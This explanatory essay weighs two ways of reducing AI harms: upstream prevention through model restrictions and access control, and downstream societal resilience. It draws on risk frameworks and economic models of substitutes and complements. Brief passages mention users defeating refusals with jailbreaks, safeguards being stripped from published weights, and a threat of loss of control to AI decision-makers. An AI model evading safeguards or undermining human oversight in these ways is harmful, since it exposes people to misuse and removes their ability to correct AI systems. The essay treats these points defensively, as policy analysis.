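# Preventing AI harms at the source or preparing society to absorb them: how the two investments interact

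## Where an AI harm can be stopped

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can do harm when people misuse them, for example to write fraudulent emails or find weaknesses in a hospital's computers, or when the systems go wrong unintentionally. Governments, AI companies and charitable funders try to reduce that harm in two broad ways. One is to work on the AI systems, for example by training models to refuse dangerous requests or limiting who can use them. The other is to prepare society, through measures such as patching software, stockpiling medicines and teaching staff to recognise scams.

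Preventing AI harms and preparing society to absorb them draw on the same budgets and often on the same experts, so funders and ministers have to divide their money and time between the two. The best split depends partly on whether spending on one weakens the case for the other. A country with excellent cyber defences might have less need to restrict AI models tightly, or the restrictions might be what gives its defenders time to work. To find out, we first need to know which spending counts as prevention and which as preparation, and for much AI safety work that isn't obvious.

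### The causal chain

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) divides the path from an AI system to societal harm into five steps. Somebody develops a capability (development), and it becomes available to users (diffusion). Someone uses it in a way that could cause harm, whether on purpose or by accident (use). That use leads to a first harmful event (initial harm), which leads to further losses, for example of lives, money or national security (impact).

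Society can intervene just before each step. Bernardi and colleagues call an action before development or diffusion a "capability-modifying intervention". They call later interventions adaptation and sort them by the step they act on. Avoidance makes harmful use harder or more costly. Defence makes the initial harm less likely or smaller if harmful use occurs. Remedy limits the consequences of the initial harm.

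"Upstream" and "downstream" are shorter names for the two groups. An upstream measure changes which AI capabilities developers create or who gets access to them. A downstream measure reduces harm without changing which capabilities exist or how far they have spread.

In spear phishing, for example, a criminal writes an email tailored to one recipient to trick that person into giving something away. The developer of a general-purpose model that writes fluent, personal messages could act upstream, both in training and at release. In training, it could teach the model to refuse requests that look like fraud, or make the model's output easier to identify as machine-written. At release, it could give users access gradually, or keep the model on its own servers and let customers reach it only through an application programming interface (API), a channel through which outside software sends requests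 to the model. It could then cut off customers who break its terms.

Suppose prevention at the source fails, and a criminal with a working model plans to steal files from an arms manufacturer by phishing its staff. To help avoid the attack, the manufacturer can make its staff's names and contact details harder to find, and the state can make punishment credible enough to deter some criminals. If the emails are sent anyway, the company relies on defence: anti-phishing training, software that flags suspicious messages, and a rule that only a few employees can open the most sensitive files, with a colleague's approval. If the criminal still gets the files and sells them to a foreign state, remedies can limit the harm. The company may have planted false documents on its servers. Stolen plans are also often of limited use without people who know how to carry them out, so the government can weaken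 the incentives for engineers to work for the buyer.

*Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, an essay for general readers by one of the paper's authors, gives a more everyday version in which the criminal is after money. Defence then includes better spam filters, and remedy includes insurance or compensation for the victims. Compensation counts as remedy because it reduces the victim's loss, even though it doesn't undo the theft.

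A measure belongs to the link on which it acts, regardless of when the work on it takes place. The company plants the false documents before the theft, but they count as remedy because they have no effect until the thief has the files. Although prison sentences follow the crime, Bernardi and colleagues count them as avoidance because the prospect of prison deters would-be criminals.

Analysts partly choose how to divide a causal chain into links. One might treat a stolen password as the initial harm, while another might treat the resulting blackout as the initial harm. Bernardi and colleagues accept that any real case has a huge number of causal steps, which analysts could map onto the scheme in several equally valid ways. They advise choosing the event of interest first and placing the other steps around it. The same measure can therefore count as avoidance in one analysis and defence in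 another. Its classification as upstream or downstream varies less, because that depends only on whether the measure changes an AI capability or its spread.

The scheme leads to quite different measures for other threats. Bernardi and colleagues worked through three of these threats to aid brainstorming, and they do not claim that the threats are likely or that the measures are good.

| Threat | Avoidance | Defence | Remedy |
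|---|---|---|---|
| Election manipulation with AI-made media | Criminal penalties for interference; proof that a human holds a social media account | Public awareness campaigns; records of where an image or video came from | Open investigations; in extreme cases, a fresh election |
| Cyberattacks on critical infrastructure | International agreements on prosecution; better detection of intruders | AI tools that find and patch weaknesses; networks for sharing information | Compensation; backup power for hospitals; rehearsed repair plans |
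| Loss of control to AI decision-makers | Limits on automation in high-stakes roles | Human sign-off on major decisions; audits; protection for whistleblowers | Stripping harmful AI decision-makers of their roles; shared incident reports |

In discussing the third threat, the paper also lists under defence heavy investment in making AI systems act as people wish even where people cannot supervise them. That is alignment research, which changes what developers build, so by the paper's own definition it belongs upstream. The slip is understandable, because when the AI system is itself the source of the danger, some of the most obvious defences involve changing the AI.

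### Resilience and how to measure it

Downstream measures need people and institutions that can carry them out. A spam filter does little for a company with nobody to install it. This capacity is usually called resilience. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), an evidence review that over 100 experts helped guide, defines it as the ability of a society's systems to "resist, absorb, recover from, and adapt to" damage.

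Their examples for cyberattacks illustrate the four verbs. Multi-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity besides a password, helps an organisation resist. Dividing a network into sealed compartments helps it absorb an attack, since staff can shut down the infected part while backup systems keep critical operations running. Offline copies of data allow it to recover without paying a ransom. Reporting the incident to a qualified body helps others adapt. Bernardi and colleagues use "resilience" a little more narrowly, for a society's capacity to keep repeating a cycle of assessing risks, choosing responses, carrying them out and checking whether they worked. Under either definition, resilience is a stock, and downstream measures are actions that draw on it. Many of these actions also add to the stock. For example, a city that rehearses restarting its power grid is better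 prepared for the next blackout, whatever causes it.

It is hard to say how much of this stock exists for AI. Bengio and colleagues call current efforts "uneven and largely untested". Procedures for responding to cyber incidents are fairly mature, while software that detects AI-generated content is at an early stage. For most measures, there is little concrete evidence that they work in an AI context, and the examples in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* draw on precedents that didn't involve AI. Funding is also small. The UK AI Security Institute's seed grants for safeguarding societal systems total at most £4 million, whereas private investment in generative AI reached $33.9 billion in 2024. That comparison doesn't prove that resilience deserves more money, since nobody has a good estimate of how much harm additional funding would prevent.

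Better measurement would help, and Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, adapted a method for it from research on disasters. They split the question of how well a country would stand up to an AI-related shock into three parts:

- **Vulnerability** covers the structural and background conditions that make a society susceptible, such as heavy reliance on digital services or, for a biological attack, dense population and poor general health.
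- **Coping capacity** covers the resources available in the immediate aftermath, such as emergency services, stocks of medicine and trained cybersecurity staff.
- **Adaptive capacity** covers policies that lower the likelihood or severity of harm over the medium to long term, such as security standards and a supply of newly trained specialists.

Nobody can observe these things directly, so an assessor chooses indicators that stand in for them. For example, the number of people in a country who use GitHub, a website where programmers share code, might stand in for the availability of cybersecurity professionals.

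Gandhi and colleagues tried the method on Australia with public data, looking at cyberattacks and at chemical and biological attacks. They did not attempt a total score. They found it difficult to judge whether Australia's performance was good enough because they had no agreed ideal and no comparable scores for other countries. An existing index of health security gave them usable detail, but they found no cybersecurity index that did. They identified specific gaps, including in medical stockpiles, screening of chemical and biological purchases, and the cyber workforce. The results are useful as a list of things to fix, but a planner would need much more to estimate how much expected loss (the probability of a harmful event multiplied by the damage it does) another million in spending would remove.

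The categories also overlap. A well-staffed hospital system, for example, makes a population less vulnerable and also helps it cope. To avoid the overlap, Gandhi and colleagues considered defining vulnerability as the harm that would follow if society made no meaningful response, but rejected that definition as too hard to put into practice. It would have suited the budget question better, because it would separate the size of the threat from the value of the response.

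They do suggest that AI developers could consult such assessments before a release, since they expect a country's resilience to affect how much caution by the developer is worthwhile. A model with some offensive cyber ability might deserve less concern in a country that is resilient to cyberattacks. Where resilience is low, the developer might set the model to refuse more requests.

In *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience*, Simons, Saeri and colleagues (2026) adapted the framework to assess what a company that deploys AI agents (systems that plan and use tools to complete tasks) does for the resilience of everyone else. They wrote 16 indicators and applied them to 21 public documents from Microsoft. Coverage was strongest where resilience and product strategy coincide, as in defensive security products, and weaker on emergency shutdown obligations and remediation for people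 harmed. These findings apply only to one company's disclosures. The indicators also combine preventing harm with responding to it. They include testing a model's capabilities before deployment and committing in advance to capability thresholds, as well as repairing the damage after an agent's error, so a company could improve its "resilience" profile through prevention alone.

### Four hard cases

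In DNA synthesis screening, firms that make custom DNA for laboratories check each order for dangerous genetic sequences before filling it. Screening is a downstream measure, even though it can stop an attack before anyone falls ill, because the AI model that might have helped design the sequence remains as capable and as widely available as before. Bengio and colleagues list screening as a way to resist, and Gandhi and colleagues put it under adaptive capacity. In the scheme of Bernardi and colleagues, it fits under avoidance, which includes limiting access to key resources, because it denies the attacker a physical ingredient. An analyst who treats the design of the sequence as the harmful use would instead call screening defence, which is also downstream.

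**Identity checks on API customers** are upstream because a company that verifies customers before letting them query a model is deciding who gets the capability, which is part of diffusion. The same check is downstream when the company sells DNA. The two are easy to confuse because Bengio and colleagues place "know-your-customer" checks right beside DNA screening as a means of resisting biological attacks.

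**Early model access for defenders.** A developer might give a new model to the maintainers of widely used software some weeks before it goes on general sale. Choosing who gets the model first is upstream, while the patches the maintainers write with it are downstream. Bernardi and colleagues also class staged release as both. Their framework includes it as a way to control diffusion, and their recommendations include it as a way to give society more time to adapt. Bengio and colleagues mention early and discounted access as something governments could encourage companies to offer for resilience work. In a budget, the cost of making other customers wait is upstream and the maintainers' wages are downstream.

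**A developer's incident response team** takes both upstream and downstream measures. Banning an account or having the model retrained to close a loophole is upstream, even though the harm has already happened. Warning victims, telling hospitals how the attackers got in and paying compensation are downstream. Halting an agent in the middle of a task is the hardest to classify. If the halt stops one run and leaves the customer's access as it was, it limits the harm from a particular use and counts as defence. If the developer withdraws the model from that customer, it has changed the model's diffusion. Simons and colleagues group halting agents and repairing errors together under coping capacity, which makes sense for their purpose because both limit damage in the moment. A planner comparing the two investments would have to split the team's payroll by activity.

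### Two words with several meanings

Much of the writing on this subject uses the word "mitigation", which has at least three meanings. In climate policy it means reduction at the source. The glossary entry *mitigation (of climate change)*, from the intergovernmental biodiversity body IPBES, gives the standard wording: human intervention to cut greenhouse gas emissions or enhance the sinks that absorb them. Adjusting to the warming that happens anyway is called "adaptation", and Bernardi and colleagues took their own term from this pairing. Disaster planners use "mitigation" to mean nearly the opposite. *Mitigation* (2017), from the United Nations office for disaster risk reduction (UNDRR), defines it as lessening the adverse impacts of a hazardous event, such as through hazard-resistant construction, and notes that climate policy uses the word differently.

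In AI policy, "mitigation" can mean almost any safeguard. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues, 2025) defines it as any action that reduces the likelihood or impact of a risk. The paper lists 831 mitigations extracted from 13 documents, ranging from training models to follow human values, which is upstream, to procedures through which people harmed by an AI system can seek redress, which is downstream. *When AI Fails, What Works?* (2026) added four categories to the taxonomy, based on responses to real AI incidents. A government could double its spending on "AI risk mitigation" in this sense without making clear whether the money went upstream or downstream. Of the three meanings of the term, only the climate one separates the two.

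"AI resilience" is an even looser term. In *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?*, Woollaston (2026) heard from more than 50 experts, who could not entirely agree on a definition. People who run backups use it to mean restoring a system after an AI agent has deleted something, while governance staff use it to mean having proof to show a regulator. Companies also apply the word to broad programmes. OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026) announced grants to 14 projects on "economic opportunity and societal resilience". Simons and colleagues warn that the term could become an empty buzzword, and note the objection that it passes responsibility to people downstream, who then have to adjust.

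This looseness also distorts the spending figures. Woollaston reports that the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit linked to the AI developer, has committed $25 billion to societal resilience. But according to a footnote in the Foundation's own account, Zaremba's *Resilience in the age of AI*, the $25 billion is shared between AI resilience and a separate programme on life sciences and curing disease. The resilience grants that the Foundation was finalising at the time came to a little more than $130 million. Even that figure can't be taken as downstream spending, because one of the resilience programme's four areas is "AI model safety", which includes alignment research.

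## What it means for prevention and resilience to be substitutes or complements

"Complement" causes as much confusion as "mitigation" does. Writers on AI risk often call upstream and downstream measures complementary, and writers on climate change often say the same of cutting emissions and adapting to warming. Ingham, Ma and Ulph (2013), in *Can adaptation and mitigation be complements?*, separate three claims that people make with the word. Applied to AI, they are:

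- **Both are worth buying.** A sensible planner would spend something on restricting dangerous models and something on protecting hospitals and power grids.
- **Both should grow with the threat.** If AI systems become more dangerous, the planner should spend more on each.
- **Making one cheaper should raise spending on the other.** If somebody finds a cheaper way to patch software, the planner should respond by restricting AI models more tightly.

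Economists call two goods complements only if a lower price for one leads people to buy more of the other. Printers and ink are complements because people buy more ink when printers are cheaper. Butter and margarine are substitutes because people buy less butter when margarine is cheaper.

Two goods can easily pass the other tests and fail this one. A household on a street with many burglaries may well want both a good front-door lock and a safe, and if burglaries doubled, it might want a better lock and a bigger safe. But if the price of safes fell by half, the household might put all its valuables in a safe and settle for an ordinary lock, since a burglar who got in would find little to take.

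A funder who already pays for both prevention and resilience has to decide what to do with the prevention budget when defences get cheaper. Knowing that both are worthwhile helps very little with this decision, which depends on whether they are substitutes or complements in the economist's sense.

### Lowering the odds and lowering the damage

Ehrlich and Becker (1972), in *Market Insurance, Self-Insurance, and Self-Protection*, introduced the terms "self-protection" and "self-insurance" to economics. Self-protection, such as buying a lock, makes a loss less likely. Self-insurance, such as buying a safe, makes the loss smaller and, despite its name, needs no insurance company. The terms also cover government measures, and Ehrlich and Yin (2012), in *The Problem of the Uninsured*, include the public safety net for health care. Courbage, Peter and colleagues, in *Prevention and Precaution*,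 use "prevention" for self-protection and self-insurance together, whereas in debates about AI the word tends to mean action at the source.

*National Adversity* (Ihori and McGuire, 2008) applies the ideas of self-protection and self-insurance to whole countries. Its example is an island where every flood does the same damage. Without dikes, the island floods every other year. Six-foot dikes reduce that to one year in six, and fifteen-foot dikes to one year in eleven. The islanders can also stockpile food in dry years to eat in wet ones. Building dikes is self-protection, and stockpiling food is self-insurance.

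Upstream measures correspond only roughly to the dikes, which make a disaster less likely, and downstream measures only roughly to the stockpile, which makes a disaster less harmful. DNA synthesis screening is downstream, but it makes attacks less likely. Removing the most dangerous knowledge from an AI model is upstream, but its main effect may be to make attacks less deadly rather than rarer. The simplest model assumes the correspondence is exact, but its conclusions depend little on that assumption.

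Ehrlich and Becker's own results mostly concern a third option, buying a policy from an insurer. Courbage (2001), in *Self-Insurance, Self-Protection and Market Insurance within the Dual Theory of Choice*, summarises them as showing that a bought policy is a substitute for self-insurance but could, surprisingly, be a complement to self-protection. This can happen when the insurer charges according to risk, because self-protection makes a loss less likely and so lowers the premium. The result for self-insurance also depends on the assumptions. Bourgeon and Picard found that a bought policy and self-insurance can be complements when losses vary in size, self-insurance has little effect on the odds of large losses, and the insurer's markup is high.

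Ihori and McGuire note that a country usually can't buy insurance against a national disaster. For AI harms, the relevant comparison is therefore between reducing their likelihood and reducing the damage they cause.

### The basic model

Imagine a planner who counts every cost and benefit to society and controls the whole budget. The planner can buy x units of prevention, which lower the probability p(x) of a harmful event, and y units of resilience, which lower the loss L(y) if the event happens. A unit of prevention costs c_x and a unit of resilience costs c_y. The planner wants to make the sum of expected loss and spending as small as possible:

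p(x)L(y) + c_x·x + c_y·y

Write p′(x) for the rate at which the probability changes as prevention increases, and L′(y) for the rate at which the loss changes as resilience increases. Both are negative, because both measures work. If some of each is worth having, the planner keeps buying prevention until the last unit saves exactly what it costs, and does the same with resilience:

−p′(x)L(y) = c_x

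−p(x)L′(y) = c_y

The left-hand side of each line is a marginal benefit, the reduction in expected loss from the last unit of spending. The marginal benefit of prevention includes L(y), the size of the loss prevention might avert. Cutting the probability of a $100 million loss by one percentage point is worth $1 million. If better backups shrink the loss to $40 million, the same cut is worth $400,000. Likewise, halving the damage from an event is worth less when the event is rarer.

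The cross-derivative of expected loss, p(x)L(y), is p′(x)L′(y), which is positive because both factors are negative. Each extra unit of resilience therefore reduces the amount by which the next unit of prevention lowers expected loss.

To find out what the planner does when the price of resilience changes, differentiate both conditions with respect to c_y and solve for the change in x:

dx/dc_y = p′(x)L′(y) / D, where D = p(x)p″(x)L(y)L″(y) − [p′(x)L′(y)]²

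The double primes show how quickly the returns to each measure diminish. D is positive at any ordinary minimum, so the whole expression has the same sign as the cross-derivative. Prevention moves in the same direction as the price of resilience, so the planner buys less prevention when resilience gets cheaper, which makes the two substitutes by the economist's definition.

Whether investment in both should grow with the threat is a separate question. If the threat multiplies expected loss by a factor greater than one, the planner buys more of both measures as long as each additional unit of either removes a smaller percentage of the remaining loss than the last. This is often plausible because people tend to take the most effective steps first.

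### An illustration

An invented example shows how one of the three claims can hold while another fails. Suppose that the expected loss, in millions of dollars a year, is 200/((1+x)(1+y)), where x and y are the units of prevention and resilience, and that each unit costs $1 million. With no spending, society expects to lose $200 million a year. The first unit of either measure cuts the loss by half, the second cuts the remaining loss by a third, and the third cuts the loss that then remains by a quarter.

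| Case | Prevention bought (x) | Resilience bought (y) | Remaining expected loss ($m) | Total spending ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 4.85 | 4.85 | 5.85 | 9.70 |
| Threat doubles | 6.37 | 6.37 | 7.37 | 12.74 |
| Resilience costs half as much | 3.64 | 8.28 | 4.64 | 7.78 |
| Prevention costs twice as much | 2.68 | 6.37 | 7.37 | 11.74 |

At the starting point, the planner buys 4.85 units each of prevention and resilience. Doubling the threat raises both to 6.37 units. Halving the price of resilience instead raises resilience to 8.28 units but lowers prevention to 3.64.

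The change happens through feedback between the two investments. If prevention stayed at 4.85 units, the lower price alone would raise resilience to 7.27. With that much resilience, the last unit of prevention would save only about $0.71 million but still cost $1 million, so the planner would cut prevention. Harm would then be more frequent, making more resilience worthwhile, and the adjustment would continue until prevention fell to 3.64 units and resilience rose to 8.28.

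Spending figures alone would not show this. The planner buys 71% more resilience at half the price, so spending on resilience falls from $4.85 million to $4.14 million. Spending on prevention falls too. Someone who saw only the two budget lines might conclude that the measures were complements because both fell. To tell substitutes from complements, an analyst needs to know how much protection the money bought.

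In practice, a ministry may have a fixed budget and be unable to return what it saves. If the planner had to keep spending the full $9.70 million, cheaper resilience would still reduce prevention, but only to 4.60 units. The savings on resilience would pay for some of the prevention the planner would otherwise have cut.

Prevention and resilience can be substitutes in the economist's sense and still be poor replacements for each other, so the planner may have good reasons to keep buying both. Suppose a government gave up prevention entirely and wanted to keep the expected loss at the original $5.85 million. It would need about 33 units of resilience to replace a package of 9.70 units in total. Replacing just the last unit of prevention would take only 1.21 extra units of resilience.

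In another case, the planner has no reason to buy both measures. Suppose that every unit of either measure removes the same percentage of whatever loss remains, so that expected loss is 200·e^(−x−y). Only the total number of units then matters, and economists call the two measures perfect substitutes. At $1 million each, the planner buys 5.30 units and can divide them in any way. If resilience becomes even slightly cheaper, the planner buys only resilience. If the threat then doubles, the planner buys more resilience but still no prevention.

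When both measures have diminishing returns, the tenth unit of patching reduces harm by a smaller proportion than the first unit of access control, so a planner will spread money across both. This situation seems more common, but anyone who claims that both investments are worthwhile still has to show that returns diminish for the harm in question.

### What the model assumes

The algebra depends on the two factors being multiplied, so it matters little that one is a probability and the other a loss. Suppose a phishing attack succeeds only if the criminal gets a working model and the email then gets past a spam filter. The probability of success is the chance of the first multiplied by the chance that the second follows. Access controls reduce one factor and the filter reduces the other, so the cross-derivative is again positive and the measures are substitutes, even though both make the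 attack less likely to succeed.

The same reasoning applies to the whole path from development through diffusion and use to harm. Any two measures are substitutes if each reduces a different factor along that path and leaves the others unchanged. For example, a safeguard that reduces the chance that a criminal can use the model also reduces the chance that the filter will have anything to stop.

The condition that each measure leaves the other factors unchanged is quite hard to meet. For example, delaying an AI model's wide release might let the same spending on patching achieve more, and an effect like that can reverse the result. The analysis also applies only to losses that society can reduce or repair, which excludes extinction.

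The model also assumes that the planner cares only about the average loss. A risk-averse government would pay extra to avoid the worst outcomes, which makes the mathematics much more complicated. *The Self-Protection Problem* (Peter, 2025), a survey of the theory, explains that even with a single possible loss, the return to self-protection need not decline smoothly as spending rises. Economists have found it very difficult to derive clear predictions about how spending responds to changes in circumstances. The substitution result is therefore a good default for a planner who minimises expected loss, but it does not necessarily hold for a risk-averse government.

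Finally, the model has one planner in charge of everything, whereas most governments, according to Ihori and McGuire, treat the two kinds of spending as totally separate. They show that this separation can result in no spending on prevention. On their island, suppose the agency in charge of stockpiles can provide full cover at a fair price, so the islanders are equally well off in wet and dry years. An agency in charge of dikes that takes the price of cover as given will see no benefit in making floods rarer, so it will build nothing.

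The mistake is to overlook that dikes reduce how much the islanders must put aside each dry year. If floods come every six years, they need to put aside a fifth of the stockpile in each of the five dry years. If floods come every eleven years, they need to put aside only a tenth. An agency that ignores this misses the main remaining reason to build dikes. Ihori and McGuire argue that the problem persists when self-insurance has diminishing returns, and that governments therefore tend to focus too much on limiting losses and too little on making them less likely.

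They draw this conclusion from theory rather than data. Still, their island example shows the risk of reading too much into the word "substitutes". When resilience gets cheaper, a coordinated planner cuts prevention only to the point where the last unit is still worth its cost, while two agencies that ignore each other could cut it to zero.

### Why economists and climate scientists disagree

Climate researchers studied these questions well before AI researchers did. In *Linking Adaptation and Mitigation in Climate Change Policy*, Kane and Shogren (2000) looked for the best mix of mitigation and adaptation using the economic theory of endogenous risk, which studies risks that people can change by their own actions. They stressed that how people adapt can change the costs and benefits of a public policy to cut emissions, a point they considered obvious but often neglected.

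Ingham and colleagues then asked whether mitigation and adaptation are complements. They found that simple economic analysis supports this if the word means that the best policy usually includes both, or that both should increase when climate damage looks worse. To test whether they are complements in the economist's sense, they built a range of models with different assumptions. Mitigation and adaptation were generally substitutes in these models, so a fall in the cost of cutting emissions should reduce the amount of adaptation.

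They did find that the two could be complements in one special case, when the cost of adapting depends on how much mitigation takes place. For example, a coastal city might find it cheaper to raise its sea wall if the sea rises slowly. Cutting emissions reduces the damage that the wall would prevent, which is a reason to build less, but it also makes the wall cheaper, which is a reason to build more. Mitigation and adaptation are complements only if the effect on cost outweighs the reduction in damage.

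Many climate scientists nevertheless describe mitigation and adaptation as complementary. Watkiss, Benzie and Klein (2015) review the literature in *The complementarity and comparability of climate change adaptation and mitigation* and attribute much of the disagreement to differences in perspective. Much of the economic research is done at the global level and reports that the two are substitutes. The scientific literature describes them as complementary "in policy terms" because they address different risks, which vary over time and from place to place.

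Both groups can be right. An economist who compares total climate damage with total spending will find that less warming reduces the need for adaptation. A scientist may be thinking of a town that will flood within ten years whatever happens to emissions now, and of an ecosystem that no local project can save if warming continues. A sensible policy includes adaptation for the town and mitigation for the ecosystem.

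If mitigation and adaptation address different risks, that is a good reason to invest in both, but it doesn't make them complements in the economist's sense. If each reduced a separate set of losses, total expected loss would be the sum of two separate terms and the cross-derivative would be zero. With no cap on total spending, a change in the price of one measure would then not affect how much the planner bought of the other. The measures would be neither substitutes nor complements, and the planner could plan them separately.

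The definitions in the literature don't help. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, defines complementarity in its *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) as a relationship in which the outcome of one response "supplements or depends on" the outcome of the other. That is loose enough to include substitutes, since adaptation can supplement mitigation while reducing the need for it. The IPCC defines substitutability as the extent to which one response can replace the other and produce an outcome of equal value, which doesn't directly describe how a planner reacts to prices.

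The IPCC's concept of synergy is the closest match to what economists call complements. Two responses have synergy when their combined effect is greater than the sum of their separate effects. The invented example above does not meet this definition. Buying 4.85 units of either prevention or resilience alone would cut the expected loss by about $166 million. Buying 4.85 units of each would cut it by about $194 million, far less than the $332 million sum of their separate effects. Two layers of protection can be much safer than one and still overlap, because the second can't avert harm that the first has already prevented.

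Some researchers do claim something closer to synergy. Yohe and Strzepek (2007), in *Adaptation and mitigation as complementary tools*, found that mitigation could make adaptation better at keeping flood risk on the Ganges and Brahmaputra within tolerable limits, although it might make adaptation less productive for some periods if the climate varied a lot. Watkiss and colleagues find less potential for complementarity at the global level than in national policy and within particular sectors, where measures can also conflict. They don't expect complementarity to happen on its own, because of institutional and governance barriers.

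Treating the whole question as a calculation also raises a practical problem. In *Can 1C of climate change adaptation replace 1C of mitigation?*, Klein, Watkiss and Benzie warn that the results of economic climate models always reflect their assumptions and are particularly misleading about extreme climate change. They suggest that policymakers may do better with risk-based approaches. Their warning doesn't refute the substitution result, which follows from its assumptions, but it does mean that a government can't use that result to work out how much mitigation it could safely drop.

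### What "complement" means in AI policy

Bernardi and colleagues, whose causal chain separates upstream from downstream measures, repeatedly use the word "complement". They ask for more attention to adaptation as "a crucial complement to capability-modification". Their arguments show which sense of the word they mean, and one suggests that the two approaches are substitutes.

Prevention at the source can fail in several ways. Some developers release models without safeguards, sometimes because safeguards make the product worse. If a developer publishes a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, small teams can cheaply remove its safeguards. Users can also get round safeguards with jailbreaks, prompts designed to defeat a model's refusals, and thieves or leakers can spread a model that its developer meant to keep private. If prevention always leaves some risk, resilience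 is still useful. This is a reason to invest in both, whatever happens to the price of either.

Bernardi and colleagues come close to saying that prevention and resilience should both grow with the threat. They think that failed safeguards have had fairly limited effects so far but that failures in more advanced systems could do more damage, so society should add adaptive measures in preparation. This argument supports more resilience as the threat grows but leaves open whether prevention should grow as well.

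They also argue from the falling cost of training AI models. They cite an estimate that OpenAI's language model GPT-3 took at least $4.6 million of computing to train in 2020, and note that two years later the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, according to another estimate they cite, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computing power than GPT-3. As more people can build a given capability, controlling it at the source means supervising more and smaller developers, which they consider impractical and undesirable. That makes prevention more expensive, and they conclude that society should invest more in resilience. In economics, this is how substitutes behave. In the invented example, doubling the price of prevention raises resilience from 4.85 units to 6.37.

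In an example from Bernardi and colleagues, a developer worried about bioterrorism might remove a model's knowledge of virology or block questions about it, but this would also hinder students and scientists, including those working to combat disease. They argue that a society that adapts well could enjoy more of the benefits of such knowledge without taking unacceptable risks. Similarly, they argue that without adaptation, the main ways to prevent unacceptable harm from models with published weights involve making them less open, while adaptation offers a better chance of keeping the benefits of openness.

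A planner weighing a restriction has to count the research and teaching it blocks, as well as the developer's own costs. Better defences leave these losses unchanged but reduce the harm that the restriction averts. The planner should therefore restrict less as defences improve, which is what it means for prevention and resilience to be substitutes. Gandhi and colleagues use the same reasoning when they suggest that a developer might set a model to refuse more requests in countries with low resilience.

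Adaptation can complement restrictions on AI models in the ordinary sense, with each covering gaps the other leaves, and still allow those restrictions to be looser. But a minister who took "complementary" in the economist's sense would respond to cheaper vaccines or faster patching by tightening the restrictions. The arguments for loosening them imply that this would usually be a mistake. It could be right if the restrictions also made the vaccines or patches more effective, for instance by giving defenders time to finish them.

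## When one investment raises the value of the other

In the basic model, prevention and resilience are substitutes because neither changes how well the other works or what it costs. That assumption is often false. Prevention may keep an attack small enough for defences to handle, or give defenders time to finish building them. Uncertainty can change the best time to act, and the two investments can share costs. Any of these can make prevention and resilience complements, but only under conditions that are easy to overlook.

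### Defences that collapse

Some defences keep helping after an attack exceeds their capacity. A $20 million compensation fund still pays out $20 million when victims lose $100 million. Other defences fail completely. If a flood breaks a levee, the water in the town behind it may rise as high as it would have without the levee.

Suppose an attack is certain and would do h million dollars of harm if there were no defence. Let K be the defence's capacity, also in millions of dollars. One kind of defence absorbs the first K million dollars of harm, leaving h − K, or zero if h is below K. Another kind collapses if h exceeds K, leaving the full h, and otherwise reduces the harm to 0.1h. The table shows how much harm a planner would avoid by raising K from 20 to 60.

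| Harm before any defence (h) | Gain if the defence absorbs ($m) | Gain if the defence collapses ($m) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40 | 0 |
| 60 | 40 | 54 |
| 30 | 10 | 27 |
| 15 | 0 | 0 |

With the absorbing defence, the extra capacity saves $40 million whether h is 100 or 60, so prevention that cuts h from 100 to 60 doesn't change the value of resilience. Cutting h below 60 lowers that value, and prevention and resilience become substitutes.

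With the collapsing defence, raising capacity from 20 to 60 does nothing against an attack of 100, which would overwhelm either defence. Once prevention has cut h to 60, the larger defence just holds. Harm is then $6 million instead of the $60 million it would be with the smaller defence, so the extra capacity prevents $54 million of harm.

The two investments are complements in the economic sense, because a lower price for resilience can lead a planner to buy more prevention. Suppose that prevention that cuts h from 100 to 60 costs $50 million, and that extra capacity that raises K from 20 to 60 also costs $50 million. Buying both would bring the total to $106 million, including $6 million of remaining harm, which is slightly worse than accepting the original $100 million of harm. Buying only one would be worse still, so the planner buys neither. If the price of the extra capacity falls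 to $30 million, the total for both drops to $86 million, and the planner buys both.

Prevention raises the value of defence only if the threat is initially too large for any defence the planner would otherwise buy, and prevention makes it small enough to defend against. If the planner already faces an attack of 60 and prevention cuts it to 30, the larger defence loses half its value, and the two investments become substitutes again.

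To raise the value of extra response capacity, prevention has to make attacks smaller. If an attack is too large for the extra capacity to help, halving its probability leaves that capacity just as useless when the attack comes. Making attacks rarer helps only if they would otherwise arrive together and compete for the same responders, as when several hospitals call one incident team in the same week.

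The climate literature contains a version of this argument. In its *Fourth Assessment Report*, the IPCC judged that without mitigation, warming would probably reach a level that makes adaptation impossible for some natural systems, which is an example of overload. For most human systems, it expected adaptation to have very high social and economic costs. That is a weaker claim, because an expensive defence may still work. Researchers are still working out how to measure resilience to AI harms, so a planner can only guess at K.

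### Time to build

Restricting an AI capability can also help defenders by holding attackers back for a while. It is usually only for a while, because any given capability gets cheaper to reproduce. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain this with a simple model:

performance = f_a(f_h(i))

Here i is the money a developer invests in computing, f_h converts dollars into computing operations, and f_a converts operations into the trained model's performance. Hardware gives more operations per dollar over time, and better algorithms get more performance out of each operation.

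These improvements have two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance takes less money to reach, so more people can reach it. Training a system to classify images with 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that a given investment produces a better model, so the biggest spenders advance while others catch up to their earlier level.

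Suppose a model becomes able to attack power grids once it passes some level of performance. The largest developer reaches that level first, followed by a mid-sized company and eventually an individual with a small budget. By then, the largest developer has a much stronger model. Society therefore gets a warning before the capability spreads widely. Pilz and colleagues argue that whether society's preparations succeed depends on how much time passes between the discovery of a harmful capability and its spread to malicious or irresponsible people.

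During that time, defenders with the leading model may be able to find weaknesses before attackers with weaker models can exploit them. Pilz and colleagues expect this to work better in cybersecurity than in biology, where even a very capable protein-predicting model might not find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a slightly weaker one. The leaders' advantage also shrinks if performance reaches a ceiling. Some dangerous models may never need a large investment. AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, took about a thousandth of the computing that OpenAI used for GPT-3, so a similar capability could reach many people with little warning.

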